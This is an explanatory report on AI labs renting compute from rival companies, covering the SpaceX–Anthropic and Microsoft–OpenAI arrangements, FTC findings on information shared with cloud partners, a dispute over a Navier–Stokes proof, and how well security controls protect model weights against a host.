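# Protecting AI model secrets when a lab trains on a competitor's computers

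## Which AI labs run on a rival's computers, and who controls what there?

Building a large AI model takes many thousands of specialized chips running together for weeks or months. Few of the companies that build such models own enough chips, so the others rent what they lack. The firms with that many machines to rent out are mostly large technology companies, and several of them also develop AI models, so a lab may keep its most valuable software on a competitor's equipment. In this report, the host is the company that owns or operates the machines, and the tenant is the lab that rents them.

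Other industries have faced similar conflicts. Banks advise companies on secret mergers while their own traders buy and sell those companies' shares. Phone companies carry traffic for smaller rivals that lease their lines. AI is unusual in how much a tenant may have to place on the host's premises and how quickly the practice has grown.

### SpaceX and Anthropic

SpaceX became a host of this kind in 2026. In February it acquired xAI, the developer of the Grok models, and with it two large data centers in Memphis, Tennessee, called Colossus and Colossus II. On May 6 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced that within the month it would take all the capacity at the first Colossus site, which is more than 300 megawatts, or over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs (the processors on which most AI models run).

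SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1* (2026), a version of the registration statement that US companies file before selling shares to the public, put Anthropic's fee at $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a reduced fee for May and June 2026. By then the deal had expanded to Colossus II and about 325,000 GPUs. Either company could leave on 90 days' notice after the first three months. The May 20 wording, copied out by the software developer and blogger Willison (2026), included the notice period but not the three-month wait. Anthropic keeps ownership and intellectual property rights in its content, its models and related data. SpaceX also told investors that it was training its next model, Grok-5, at Colossus II, where Anthropic was renting capacity.

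Anthropic, the tenant, gave its own account of the deal in its *Form S-1* (2026) on October 26. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares that filing's wording with SpaceX's. The deal had more than doubled since June, when the terms came to roughly $44 billion to $46 billion at their full rate. Anthropic had now agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion over terms extending into 2029, or about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity, which Anthropic expected in December. Either company can still leave on 90 days' notice, but under the new terms neither can give notice until fixed periods end in January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for the other. The earliest exits are therefore in early April and at the end of May 2027, and Anthropic may spend less than the $120.5 billion maximum. The terms may also change again, since Anthropic has continued to revise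 its registration statement, including in *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1* (2026) on November 17.

Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, wrote in May that SpaceX had asked for the short commitment, and the company told its regulator that it could easily rent the capacity out again. SpaceX also told investors that the structure allows it to take capacity back for its own projects. Since then, SpaceX has come to depend on the rent. Cape Fear Advisors found that one unnamed customer supplied 34.5 percent of SpaceX's third-quarter revenue, about $5.03 billion, and Bloomberg has reported that the customer is Anthropic. By late November, Anthropic and Google together brought in more than half of SpaceX's revenue, according to *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026). SpaceX therefore has a strong commercial reason to keep its tenants' trust, but it also has a weaker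 model than they do and much to gain from learning how theirs work.

### What a lab places on rented machines

How much Anthropic exposes at Colossus depends on what it does there. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has them and matching code can run the model without having paid to create it. The methods are the unpublished knowledge behind the weights: the architecture (how the parts of the network fit together), the training recipe, the choice of data, the code, and the experiments that failed. A competitor who learned the methods could train a comparable model and save money by avoiding the dead ends. A host may also hold usage data, which records who uses the machines or the model, when, and how much. This data contains no engineering secrets as such, but a host could learn from it about a rival's growth and customers.

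Training sets a model's weights by adjusting these numbers a little at a time as the machines process enormous quantities of data. During training, the weights, code and data are all on the rented machines. Inference runs the finished model to answer requests. It requires the weights, the code that runs them and the customers' prompts, but the training recipe and the record of failed experiments can stay elsewhere. A lab that only runs inference on a rival's machines therefore risks exposing its current model but keeps back much of what it would need to make the next one.

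Anthropic's public statement about Colossus concerns inference, and said the capacity would directly benefit Claude Pro and Claude Max subscribers. The public record does not show whether Anthropic trains models on SpaceX's machines, because the companies gave no purpose for the capacity when they described the later, larger agreements.

Across all its hosts, though, Anthropic uses most of its computing for research. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, put the compute and infrastructure cost of research and development at $9.7 billion in the first half of 2026, against $2.4 billion for serving customers. The $9.7 billion probably includes other research costs, because Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, reported from the same filing that all compute and infrastructure came to 55 percent of revenue, or about $9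 billion. Research would still account for well over half of that total. Neither figure is broken down by host.

### The other arrangements

Google, Amazon and Microsoft, three of Anthropic's other hosts, also build models. Anthropic owes them at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses their machines, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026), which uses the minimums in an amendment of November 2. That is about 31 percent of the compute and infrastructure Anthropic had signed for at that date. Its total purchase and lease obligations had risen to $900.9 billion in the amendment of November 10, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Much of the money not committed to Google, Amazon or Microsoft goes to suppliers with no frontier model, such as the cloud companies Nscale and Lambda.

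There is better evidence that Anthropic trains Claude in the big clouds than at SpaceX. Anthropic said in May that it trains and runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs (AI processors) and Nvidia GPUs. It didn't name the data centers, but the Trainium chips and TPUs are probably in Amazon's and Google's. Nvidia's chips are in almost every data center, so their use doesn't show whether Anthropic trains at Microsoft or SpaceX.

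OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, trained its earlier GPT models on Microsoft's Azure cloud and has since added other providers. In summer 2025 it began using Google's cloud for ChatGPT, without disclosing a price. That October it committed to buying another $250 billion of Azure services, and days later it announced a seven-year, $38 billion agreement with Amazon to serve ChatGPT and train new models. These figures are a year old, and the contracts may well have grown.

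SpaceX also rents computers to Google, which is itself a host to Anthropic. Reuters reported the fee and the number of chips in *SpaceX lands Google AI compute deal after Anthropic pact ahead of IPO* (2026). Robonomics, in *SpaceX*, reproduced the exit clause, which lets either company give 90 days' notice after December 31, 2026. Another tenant is Reflection AI, a young American lab that develops open models. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX Reflection AI deal*, reported that it rents Nvidia's GB300 systems at Colossus II and that either side can leave on 90 days' notice after three months. A lab that publishes its weights is less at risk from a host that might copy them, but its methods and unreleased models are as sensitive as any other lab's.

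| Tenant and host | Host's own models | Size and term | Documented use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic on SpaceX | Grok | Up to $120.5 billion, into 2029; either side can end it on notice from early 2027 | Inference. No public evidence of training |
| Anthropic on Google | Gemini | At least $121.3 billion, April 2026 to July 2033 | Training and inference, on Google's TPU chips |
| Anthropic on Amazon | Nova | At least $110.0 billion, May 2026 to April 2036 | Training and inference, on Amazon's Trainium chips |
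| Anthropic on Microsoft | MAI | At least $44.9 billion, November 2026 to June 2033 | Not specified. No public evidence of training |
| OpenAI on Microsoft | MAI | A further $250 billion, announced October 2025 | Training and inference |
| OpenAI on Amazon | Nova | $38 billion over seven years, announced November 2025 | Training and inference, as announced |
| OpenAI on Google | Gemini | Undisclosed | Inference for ChatGPT. No public evidence of training |
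| Google on SpaceX | Grok | $920 million a month, October 2026 to June 2029, or about $30 billion; about 110,000 GPUs | Not specified |
| Reflection on SpaceX | Grok | $150 million a month, July 2026 through 2029, or about $6.3 billion | Not specified |

Anthropic has also arranged to buy TPU capacity for delivery between 2028 and 2031, at an estimated cost of $125 billion to $150 billion. Google is one of several suppliers. Anthropic does not include this amount in its table of obligations.

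Another SpaceX contract differs in that the host's access to the tenant's information was part of the deal. In April 2026 SpaceX agreed to supply computing capacity to Cursor, a company that makes AI tools for programmers, and took an option to buy the company. SpaceX told investors that it expected access to Cursor's data on how developers work to improve the training of Grok. The two companies have since signed a merger agreement. SpaceX also held talks over the summer about leasing capacity to Microsoft, according to people familiar with the matter cited in The Information's *How SpaceX’s AI Unit Turned Itself Into an AI Cloud Firm*.

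### Why labs accept it

Labs run on rivals' computers mainly because computing capacity is scarce. Anthropic told investors that its work depends on "access to enormous and increasing quantities of specialized compute" and warned that it competes for this supply with some of the world's richest technology firms (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Anthropic had to ration customers' access before its deal with SpaceX, according to Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*, while its annualized revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $30 billion. On the day it announced the deal, it doubled the five-hour usage limits on Claude Code, its programming tool.

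SpaceX could also deliver at once, because Colossus was already built. Anthropic's 5-gigawatt agreement with Google and the chip designer Broadcom only begins to supply capacity in 2027, and Amazon had promised nearly 1 gigawatt by the end of 2026. Such fast access is expensive. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, traced the company's third-quarter loss to short-term capacity. SpaceX's largest customer paid it about the same amount that quarter, so most of the $5 billion probably went to SpaceX.

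SpaceX had its own reasons to rent out Colossus 1. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, cited a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had struggled to use the site for Grok because of delays in the links to its other campuses, an aging network and a mix of chip generations. Musk said SpaceX had already moved its training to Colossus II.

The big cloud companies also invest in labs that pay them for computing. Zinner reported that Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's shares under an agreement signed in March and offered up to $20 billion more on conditions, while Amazon bought about $5 billion and offered up to $15 billion more. Microsoft is also a shareholder. A cloud company that owns part of a lab loses something if it harms that lab. This gives the lab some protection, but the protection is weak where the company's own models are worth more to it than its stake.

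Anthropic warned investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could put their own computing needs first and could "gain insight" into its business that would inform their competitive strategies. To address this, it leases computing equipment through a program called Anthropic Direct, in data centers that outside partners find, power and manage. Rent over the five-year leases totals $125.2 billion. The program removes competitors from some of the data centers Anthropic uses, but outside companies still run them.

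### Who controls each layer

A rented data center can be thought of as a stack of layers. The bottom layer is the building, with its power supply, cooling, doors and guards. The next is the network that connects the machines to each other and to the outside world, followed by the physical machines, with their processors, memory and disks. The management software runs above the machines. It starts them, assigns them work, monitors their health and installs updates. The top layer holds the tenant's own software, including the training code, and the model weights.

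A lab can rent whole machines, in which case it usually installs its own operating system and decides what runs. Or it can use a managed cloud service, such as Amazon's Bedrock, through which Amazon's customers can use Claude. In a managed service, the host also operates the software, and the lab supplies a model or a job to run. Virtual machines are one of many arrangements in between. The tenant controls an operating system that runs on top of the host's software.

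| Layer | Lab rents whole machines | Lab uses a managed cloud service |
|---|---|---|
| Building and power | Host | Host |
| Network | Host; the tenant can encrypt its traffic | Host |
| Physical machines | Host owns and repairs them; the tenant has their use | Host |
| Management software | Shared: the host can usually still monitor, restart and update the hardware, and the tenant runs the operating system and assigns the work | Host |
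| Tenant's own software | Tenant | Tenant supplies the model or code; the host runs it |

The host controls the three lowest layers in both cases, so renting whole machines reduces what the host can see but doesn't hide everything. Encryption protects data on a disk or in transit, but a processor ordinarily needs readable data to compute, and the host owns the processor. Staff who replace failed parts have physical access to the machines, and the measurements used to keep power and cooling stable also show when a large job is running.

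Outsiders often can't tell which column a deal belongs in. SpaceX described the capacity it rents to Anthropic as GPUs backed by processors, storage and high-speed networking. That sounds like whole machines, but the description leaves out who administers them. Anthropic has its own software at the top of the stack, a "proprietary orchestration layer" that assigns work to chips across providers. In principle, a lab could use such a system to keep its most sensitive work away from the hosts it trusts least. A deal can also involve more than one host. Microsoft rents some of its GPU capacity from other companies, so a lab that signs with Microsoft may be relying on the staff and physical security of a firm it has no contract with.

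### Three questions for any safeguard

Contracts, internal walls, regulation and encryption protect secrets in different ways, so it helps to ask the same questions about each. The first is who can see the secret, meaning which people and systems at the host are technically able to read the weights, the methods or the usage data, whatever their intentions. Encryption that the host cannot undo reduces the number who can, but a promise not to look does not.

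Misuse would also be hard to notice. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the tenant lab wouldn't find anything missing. Theft of methods is even harder to detect, because a host that suddenly improves its own model may have stolen an idea, hired someone who knew it, or worked it out alone, and these look much the same from outside.

The third is who can act if someone does notice, how fast they can act, and whether the penalty is large enough to matter to a company of this size. A tenant's most immediate sanction is to leave, and the contracts differ greatly on how easily it can. From early 2027 Anthropic can leave SpaceX on 90 days' notice without giving a reason. It has committed to Amazon until April 2036 and can leave early only if Amazon seriously breaches the agreement and fails to fix the breach.

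## What does a host learn from contracts and everyday operation?

A host can learn a lot about a tenant without breaking into anything. The tenant shares some information under contract, often because the host is also an investor or a sales partner. The host learns more by running the machines, and still more if it sells the tenant's model to its own cloud customers. The next section covers the separate danger of copying a model's weights without permission.

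### What labs have handed over

The best public evidence comes from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. In January 2024 it ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Google's parent company, Alphabet, to supply documents about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. It issued the orders under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it study business practices without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The companies sent contracts, internal strategy papers and written answers until September 2024, and the FTC's technology staff published their findings in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025).

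The staff found that the labs had shared their models, their methods for developing models, confidential work on chip design, and suggestions for improving the cloud companies' networking, storage and other products. Much of this passed through ordinary emails and meetings between teams. At least one partnership also embedded employees of one company in the other, and one company called these employees "the primary vehicle" for passing on technology.

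The cloud companies received commercial information too. At least one could see how many customers its partner had, and one tracked its partner's weekly revenue. At least one partnership contract required the lab to share financial and performance figures. One company in the study called this kind of information "very sensitive".

Some of the internal papers show why the cloud companies wanted access. One company described its partnerships as a bridge until its own model could compete. Another paper raised the risk of cloud companies "cloning" their partners' research. The most direct evidence of intended use concerns a cloud company that had access to the outputs of its partner's models and planned to train its own models on them. Its staff wrote that the data could speed up their development work.

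The FTC staff removed most names to protect trade secrets, so readers usually can't tell which company wrote what. But the staff wrote that "multiple" partnerships gave the cloud company access to some of the lab's core technology, a category in which they included models, training methods and source code. Two of the three partnerships were Anthropic's, so Amazon, Google or both must have had some access to Anthropic's core technology by September 2024. That access may have been limited, since a cloud company that offers a lab's model to its own customers already has access to the model in some sense.

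The staff established what the cloud companies received and, in one case, what a company planned to do with it, but they did not trace whether any of it improved a competing model. They said they had not assessed whether anyone broke the law, and that their findings might not apply to other deals between labs and cloud companies. The private documents are now more than two years old. One company described more ordinary contact between partners, telling the agency that its employees met the other side to answer questions, offer feedback and report on performance and finances.

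These deals were partnerships that combined cloud contracts with billions of dollars of investment and joint product plans. The cloud companies got much of their access through the partnership terms, which a lab that only rents machines need not accept.

Chip design may be the hardest of these exchanges for a lab to give up. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all design their own AI chips, and they can do this better if they know which calculations take the most time in large models. Anthropic has said that it works closely with Annapurna Labs, Amazon's chip unit, on future generations of Trainium. Such work gives the lab chips that suit its models, but the host also learns in detail what those models need. One participant told the FTC that joint design work had benefited the cloud company by producing chips with more performance for the money.

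### Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology

Microsoft holds a licence to many of OpenAI's secrets, so it doesn't have to work them out from the machines. In October 2025, when it owned about 27 percent of OpenAI's for-profit company, Microsoft (2025) announced a new agreement that spelled out its rights. Several of those rights depended on artificial general intelligence (AGI), broadly meaning AI that can match people at most kinds of work. Microsoft (2026) announced changes to the agreement the following April.

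| OpenAI technology | Microsoft's rights, October 2025 | What changed in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models and products | Through 2032, including models made after AGI; exclusive until AGI | Still through 2032, no longer exclusive |
| Architecture, weights, and code for running and fine-tuning models | Microsoft keeps its rights; the companies gave no separate end date | No separate announcement |
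| Research, meaning the confidential methods used to develop models | Until a panel of experts confirms AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | No announcement |
| Consumer hardware | None | No announcement |

The rights to weights and architecture would matter most to a competitor. Microsoft and OpenAI excluded weights and architecture from their definition of research, so Microsoft keeps those rights when its research rights end. The definition does include any model that OpenAI intends only for internal use.

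Microsoft presented the April 2026 amendment as a simplification and did not mention the research rights, so they probably continue. But the amendment also made OpenAI's revenue payments independent of its technical progress, and the companies may have changed the AGI condition on the research rights as well.

The October agreement also let Microsoft pursue AGI alone or with other partners. If Microsoft uses OpenAI's technology to do so before OpenAI declares AGI, the resulting models are subject to limits on computing power. Microsoft said these limits were much larger than the systems used to train the leading models in 2025, so they would have left it plenty of room to build a competitor that year.

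Microsoft is openly using its rights. On an earnings call in spring 2026, it told investors that it was "innovating on OpenAI IP" to evaluate products and cut costs, and that its own MAI models were already generating images in Bing and PowerPoint. Neowin's *Microsoft Q3 2026 Earnings* also quoted Microsoft as saying on the call that it has royalty-free access to a frontier model until 2032 and "fully" plans "to exploit it".

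Mustafa Suleyman, who has led Microsoft's own work on AI models, told Fortune (2025) that the company had a "best-of-both environment", where it could pursue its own superintelligence and still work closely with OpenAI. According to Semafor, he refuses to let Microsoft distill existing AI models, which means training a new model on the outputs of a more advanced one. Microsoft chose this policy itself, and outsiders have no way to check that it is followed.

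### Access in practice

Microsoft's announcements describe what it may use but not what OpenAI must deliver or how quickly. Press reports from 2024 and 2025 suggest that the two companies argued about those delivery terms.

Semafor's *Microsoft’s star AI chief peers into OpenAI’s code, highlighting an unusual rivalry* (June 2024) cited people familiar with the matter who said that Suleyman, who had joined Microsoft that year, had been studying the algorithms behind models such as GPT-4. The sources said Microsoft had access to products that OpenAI had launched but not to its most secret research. Microsoft often saw products long before the public did, because the two companies prepared them together. Microsoft, OpenAI and Suleyman declined to comment.

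The same article reports that Microsoft built the computers on which OpenAI trained its models, and that some of its engineers had to learn in intimate detail how OpenAI's algorithms worked to do that job. The engineers of any host that designs a system around a tenant's training work will need some knowledge of this kind, whether or not the host has a licence.

Relations became more difficult that autumn. Holmes, in *Microsoft's AI Guru Wants Independence From OpenAI. That's Easier Said Than Done*, described a video call in which Suleyman wanted OpenAI's staff to explain how o1, a new model that reasoned through a problem before answering, worked. He was annoyed that OpenAI had not given Microsoft documentation of how it had built that ability. According to a New York Times report summarized in Beebom's *Microsoft AI Chief Apparently Yelled at OpenAI Employees; Cracks Starting to Appear?*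 (2024), Suleyman also shouted at an OpenAI employee about slow transfers. Some OpenAI staff took offense when Microsoft engineers downloaded important software without following the agreed procedure. These accounts come mostly from unnamed people, and the last is second-hand.

Microsoft reportedly had trouble finding out how o1 worked, even though it had a licence, a large investment in OpenAI and direct access to its leaders. A licence lets a company use a method, but its engineers still need documents, code and usually someone to explain them. A host without such a licence has far less information, and would probably learn little about methods just from running the machines.

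According to the Semafor article, OpenAI had little to fear from Microsoft's access, since anything Microsoft saw would soon be out of date. This argument has some merit, but it's less reassuring for a lab that stays on a competitor's machines for years, because the competitor can keep looking. The argument also depends on OpenAI being able to hold back its newest work, and a lab that trains on its host's computers has to put that work on them.

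### What the machines reveal

To keep a large data center running, every host has to measure how much power the machines draw, how hot they get, how much data crosses the network and which parts are failing. These measurements are called telemetry, and a tenant can't reasonably ask the host to stop taking them.

In an ordinary cloud service, where customers pay for what they use, billing records show which services a lab bought, how many machines of each type it ran, and for how long. Bills show much less when a lab rents whole machines at a fixed monthly price. SpaceX charges Anthropic for capacity, so SpaceX learns nothing from the invoice that it didn't already know when it signed the contract.

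A host can estimate the size of a training run from these records. The total computation is roughly the number of chips multiplied by the top speed of each chip, the running time, and the share of that top speed the chips reach in practice. Suppose a tenant runs 100,000 chips for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, and each chip can do at most 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. The run can then use at most 7.8 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. If the chips reach between 30 and 50 percent of their top speed, the total is between 2.3 × 10<sup>26</sup> and 3.9 × 10<sup>26</sup>.

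The host knows how many chips it rented out and how fast they are, and it can estimate from its power readings when they were busy. It could therefore work out the lab's training compute to within a factor of two during the run.

A host could also often tell from telemetry whether a tenant is training or running inference, though less easily when the tenant mixes the two or runs many small experiments at once. Large training runs tend to keep thousands of chips busy together for weeks, with heavy traffic between them. Inference load depends on customer demand, so it usually rises during working hours and falls at night. The host could also see when a long run stopped and demand for inference grew, which might suggest that a new model was coming.

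A competitor would most want to know a lab's training data, its recipe, the ideas behind its architecture and whether the run worked. This information is in the tenant's own software and files, for which telemetry records only the amount of data stored and moved. Telemetry doesn't directly show whether a run worked, because one that stops after three weeks may have failed, finished early or moved to another data center.

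Support conversations can reveal more to a host than any measurement. The FTC staff found that labs met their cloud partners regularly to fix problems that were blocking their work. An engineer who reports that a job keeps failing may have to explain what the job does, how it divides the work between machines, or why it needs so much memory. A lab can limit what its engineers say, but vague descriptions of faults slow repairs, and every idle day on a large cluster costs a lot of money.

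A host also needs to know what its tenants will want, because it orders chips and builds data centers years ahead. According to FTC staff, one cloud company internally described its partnership with a lab as a "multi-year crystal ball into the future needs of AI infrastructure". The company expected this knowledge to help it compete with other clouds.

A rival that knows the size and timing of a lab's next training run can plan its own spending and releases around it. Labs and hosts already publish much of this information, though. SpaceX has announced how many chips it rents to Anthropic, and Anthropic has told investors how much it spends on research. Telemetry gives the host more detail, months before any public filing. A lab can reduce what each host sees by spreading its work over several providers, as Anthropic does, so that no single host can work out the total.

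There is no public evidence that a host has passed a tenant's telemetry to its own model developers. If one did, outsiders would be unlikely to find out, because the host's operations staff have a legitimate reason to look at the same records.

### Customer content and usage data

Amazon, Google and Microsoft have long treated customer content differently from the records their own systems produce in their standard cloud terms. Customer content is what the customer puts on the machines, such as a lab's weights, code and prompts. The companies broadly promise to use it only to provide the service or where the law requires it. They keep more freedom over their own systems' records, because they need them for billing, planning and repairs.

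The line is sensible, but a promise about content doesn't protect information about a lab's business. A host can honestly say that it never looks at its customers' data and still know how many machines a lab uses and how fast that number is growing. Labs that spend tens of billions of dollars also negotiate their own contracts, which they rarely publish in full. Under its deal with SpaceX, for example, Anthropic keeps the rights to its "related data", but the public description doesn't make clear whether that includes the measurements SpaceX takes of its own equipment.

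The host learns much more when it also resells the model. Amazon's Bedrock and its equivalents at Google and Microsoft offer models from many companies, and customers sign up with the cloud company and pay it. To bill them, the cloud company has to know who they are, which models they use and how much they use them, so it can also see when they switch from one model to another. It needs no special agreement with the lab to get this information.

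All three companies also offer their own models alongside those of other companies. The FTC staff found that at least one of them tracked how often customers chose its models over other companies' and used the figures in business decisions. A company could use such records to learn which model sizes, prices and response times sell best, which would help it decide what to build next. Its sales staff could also see which large customers were spending heavily on a rival's model and offer them something cheaper. The FTC staff reached no conclusion on whether cloud companies had changed their own models in response to what they saw.

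This concern also applies to labs in which the cloud companies have not invested. Microsoft said in 2024 that its catalog had nearly 1,700 models, and it could see usage of them on its platform whoever had made them. Retailers also complain about a marketplace's access to usage figures when it sells its own goods next to theirs, and a later section covers the competition cases that followed.

A cloud company ordinarily sees only the sales made on its own platform, but a partnership can show it more. The FTC staff pointed out that without a partnership, the host might not see a lab's revenue from a competing cloud or from customers who buy directly from the lab. Some of the figures that cloud partners received covered those direct sales.

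A host that resells a model and runs it itself also processes customers' prompts and the model's answers, which can be more valuable than any usage record. Companies paste in unreleased code, legal documents and research. The host's terms may forbid it to read them, but customers have to rely on that promise, and a dispute in 2026 showed how hard it is to check whether such a promise is kept.

### The Navier–Stokes dispute

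On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. It shows that a flow can develop a singularity, a point where the mathematics breaks down, in finite time. The problem was one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million each. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been working together on closely related problems. They had relied heavily on AI tools, including OpenAI's coding tool, Codex.

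The dispute raises the same problem as hosting, although OpenAI was not renting computers to Buckmaster. He had typed unpublished research into a system owned by a company working on the same question, and only that company could see what happened to his text afterwards.

Buckmaster found the speed of OpenAI's result suspicious. According to Willison, the two mathematicians worked for almost a year, mostly with Claude and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and made their breakthrough on August 15. OpenAI had its proof about three weeks later. Scientific American reports that Buckmaster said he didn't know how OpenAI's team had reconstructed the details of the mathematicians' approach so quickly. He asked OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck whether the model had been able to use his Codex prompts, which he had thought were private.

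That conversation took place in a meeting on September 6 that went badly. Buckmaster says OpenAI offered him sole authorship of a paper that would credit its model with the solution, and that Bubeck wanted to leave out Alpöge, who worked for a competitor. Buckmaster says that when he threatened to go to the press, someone asked him the question Live Science later used as a title, *Why would you ruin your career?* Late on September 7, he and Alpöge published their own results, along with his account of what happened.

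OpenAI denies that it used Buckmaster's work. It says its effort began on September 1, after its researchers heard rumors that two of the seven prize problems had been solved and set a new internal model to work on the rest. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents took part, at a cost in the millions of dollars. According to Smithsonian Magazine, OpenAI also says that nothing Buckmaster had typed into Codex in the previous two months could have influenced its system, including through training.

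The two proofs might be similar for an innocent reason. According to Quanta Magazine, both teams built on the work of Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians who had found an unusual approach to the problem. A strong model that started from their papers could well arrive at a similar argument by itself, and 10,000 agents could do so quickly.

OpenAI's published denial covers two months, including the August breakthrough, but not the earlier part of a project that had lasted almost a year. This doesn't show that OpenAI used the older prompts, but only OpenAI's records could settle whether it did.

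OpenAI says it started work because it had heard rumors that other people had succeeded on problems of this kind. Knowing that a problem can be solved helps a company decide where to spend its money, and people pass on this kind of information in conversation. A provider could therefore keep every promise about its customers' prompts and still gain from hearing what a customer had achieved.

An outsider therefore can't tell whether OpenAI's model learned from the prompts, someone at the company read them, the rumors set the direction, or the model found the proof from published work alone, because each could lead to the same proof on the same date. To find out, an investigator would need to know who opened Buckmaster's records, what data OpenAI trained the model on, and what information the agents could see as they worked. OpenAI holds all of that evidence, and a mathematician can't recover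 it by comparing the two proofs.

Buckmaster was better placed than most tenants would be, because he knew exactly what he had written and when, and OpenAI published a detailed result that he could compare with his own. A lab that suspects its host of borrowing a training method usually has only the host's finished model to examine, because companies seldom publish how they train their models.

### How strong the evidence is

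The evidence is strongest on information that labs have agreed to share and weakest on the hidden misuse they might fear most. The table lists the best-supported claims first.

| Claim | Standing | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft may use OpenAI's models through 2032 | Documented | Microsoft announced the terms and says it is using them |
| Labs have given cloud partners models, methods, chip plans and financial figures | Documented | Company records that the FTC staff reviewed, up to September 2024 |
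| A cloud company uses sales data on rivals' models in business decisions | Documented | The same records, for at least one company |
| A cloud company planned to train on its partner's outputs | Documented as a plan | No public evidence that it did so |
| A host can estimate the size and timing of a tenant's training runs | Very plausible | It follows from records that hosts need to run their machines |
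| A host gives that information to its own model team | Plausible | The incentive exists, but no public case does |
| A host works out a tenant's methods from telemetry alone | Speculative | Even Microsoft struggled to learn how o1 worked |
| A provider secretly learned from a customer's prompts | Speculative | Buckmaster's suspicion is the best-known example; OpenAI denies it |

SpaceX is hard to place in this ranking because the FTC study ended before SpaceX became a host, and the full text of its contract with Anthropic isn't public. Its deal with Cursor suggests that it considers a tenant's data valuable for training Grok, but Cursor agreed to that arrangement, and nothing in the public terms suggests that Anthropic has agreed to anything similar.

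## Could a host copy a tenant's model weights?

A host's management could probably copy a tenant's weights if the tenant relied on ordinary security. The host's processors need readable weights to run the model, and ordinary security is designed to stop outsiders. There is no public case of a host copying a tenant's weights, and a host that tried would take a serious legal and commercial risk.

### Why a host is different from a hacker

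A hacker who wants a model's weights has to break in, find the weights, and get a very large amount of data out before anyone notices. Security teams try to make each of these steps hard. A host can skip most of them, because it already runs the building, the network and the machines.

A limit on outgoing data works against an outside thief but not against the host. Anthropic put such a limit first in its list of notable security controls in a February 2026 risk report. The weights of a large model fill several terabytes, while the text it sends to customers takes up very little space, so a lab can slow outgoing traffic without much harm to its service. If the weights fill 4 terabytes and a thief can send out at most 10 megabytes a second, copying them would take more than four and a half days of continuous traffic, which would give the lab time to notice and cut the connection.

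The limit works because an intruder has to move the weights past a point the tenant controls. The host doesn't, since the weights are already in its building. The host also runs the underlying network, so the tenant's traffic records might show nothing unusual.

Several of the other controls in Anthropic's report would also do less against a host than against an intruder.

| Control | Effect on an intruder | Effect on a host |
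|---|---|---|
| Limit on outgoing data | Makes a large theft slow and easier to notice | Little, because the weights are already on the host's premises |
| A second employee must approve access to weights | One stolen account is not enough | Little, because the rule covers Anthropic's accounts and not the host's staff |
| Only approved devices and network locations can sign in | Stolen passwords don't work from elsewhere | Little, because the host controls the machines beneath the tenant's sign-in system |
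| Rules on where weights can be stored | Block copies to outside storage | Uncertain, because Anthropic enforces them with the cloud company's own tools |
| Central logs with automatic alerts | Show unusual activity | Partial, because the logs cover only what the tenant's software can observe |

Confidential computing, the subject of a later section, is meant to keep the host itself from reading the weights while the model runs.

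### RAND's five security levels

Most discussion of weight security uses a scale of five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each defined by the strongest attacker that a system should be able to stop. The scale comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024), a report from the research organization RAND that also identified 38 distinct ways of attacking a lab's weights.

| Level | Attackers the system should stop | Where a host might fall |
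|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make opportunistic attacks with moderate effort | |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | One of the host's technicians, acting alone |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading cyber institutions, such as intelligence agencies | The host's management, judged by money and skill |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those institutions | |

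A single dishonest technician is roughly the kind of insider that SL3 is meant to stop, although the tenant didn't hire this person and can't supervise them. A host's management is harder to classify. A company like Google or Microsoft employs some of the world's best security engineers, which puts it near SL4. But RAND graded attackers mostly by their skill, budget and infrastructure, and a host's main advantage is that it lawfully possesses the machines. A system that keeps out a foreign intelligence agency could therefore still be vulnerable to the host.

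Labs are also concentrating their weights in data centers. In *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety organization FAR.AI, the speaker said labs sometimes still keep weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, but expected this to decline. Moving weights into data centers removes many opportunities for ordinary thieves but makes labs more dependent on whoever runs those centers.

Several groups are now working toward SL5, the top of the scale. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND report, has proposed a national effort to reach it in the United States. Nevo argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that AI models will themselves make weaker attackers more dangerous. A task force at the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, is developing an SL5 standard. According to the institute's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, it is to cover cyber, physical, insider and supply-chain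 security. A first version of a standard, the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, followed in 2026. It defines SL5 as security that could plausibly defeat top-priority operations by institutions whose expertise is years ahead of what is publicly known. It also calls for rules that are designed for AI data centers and slow researchers as little as possible.

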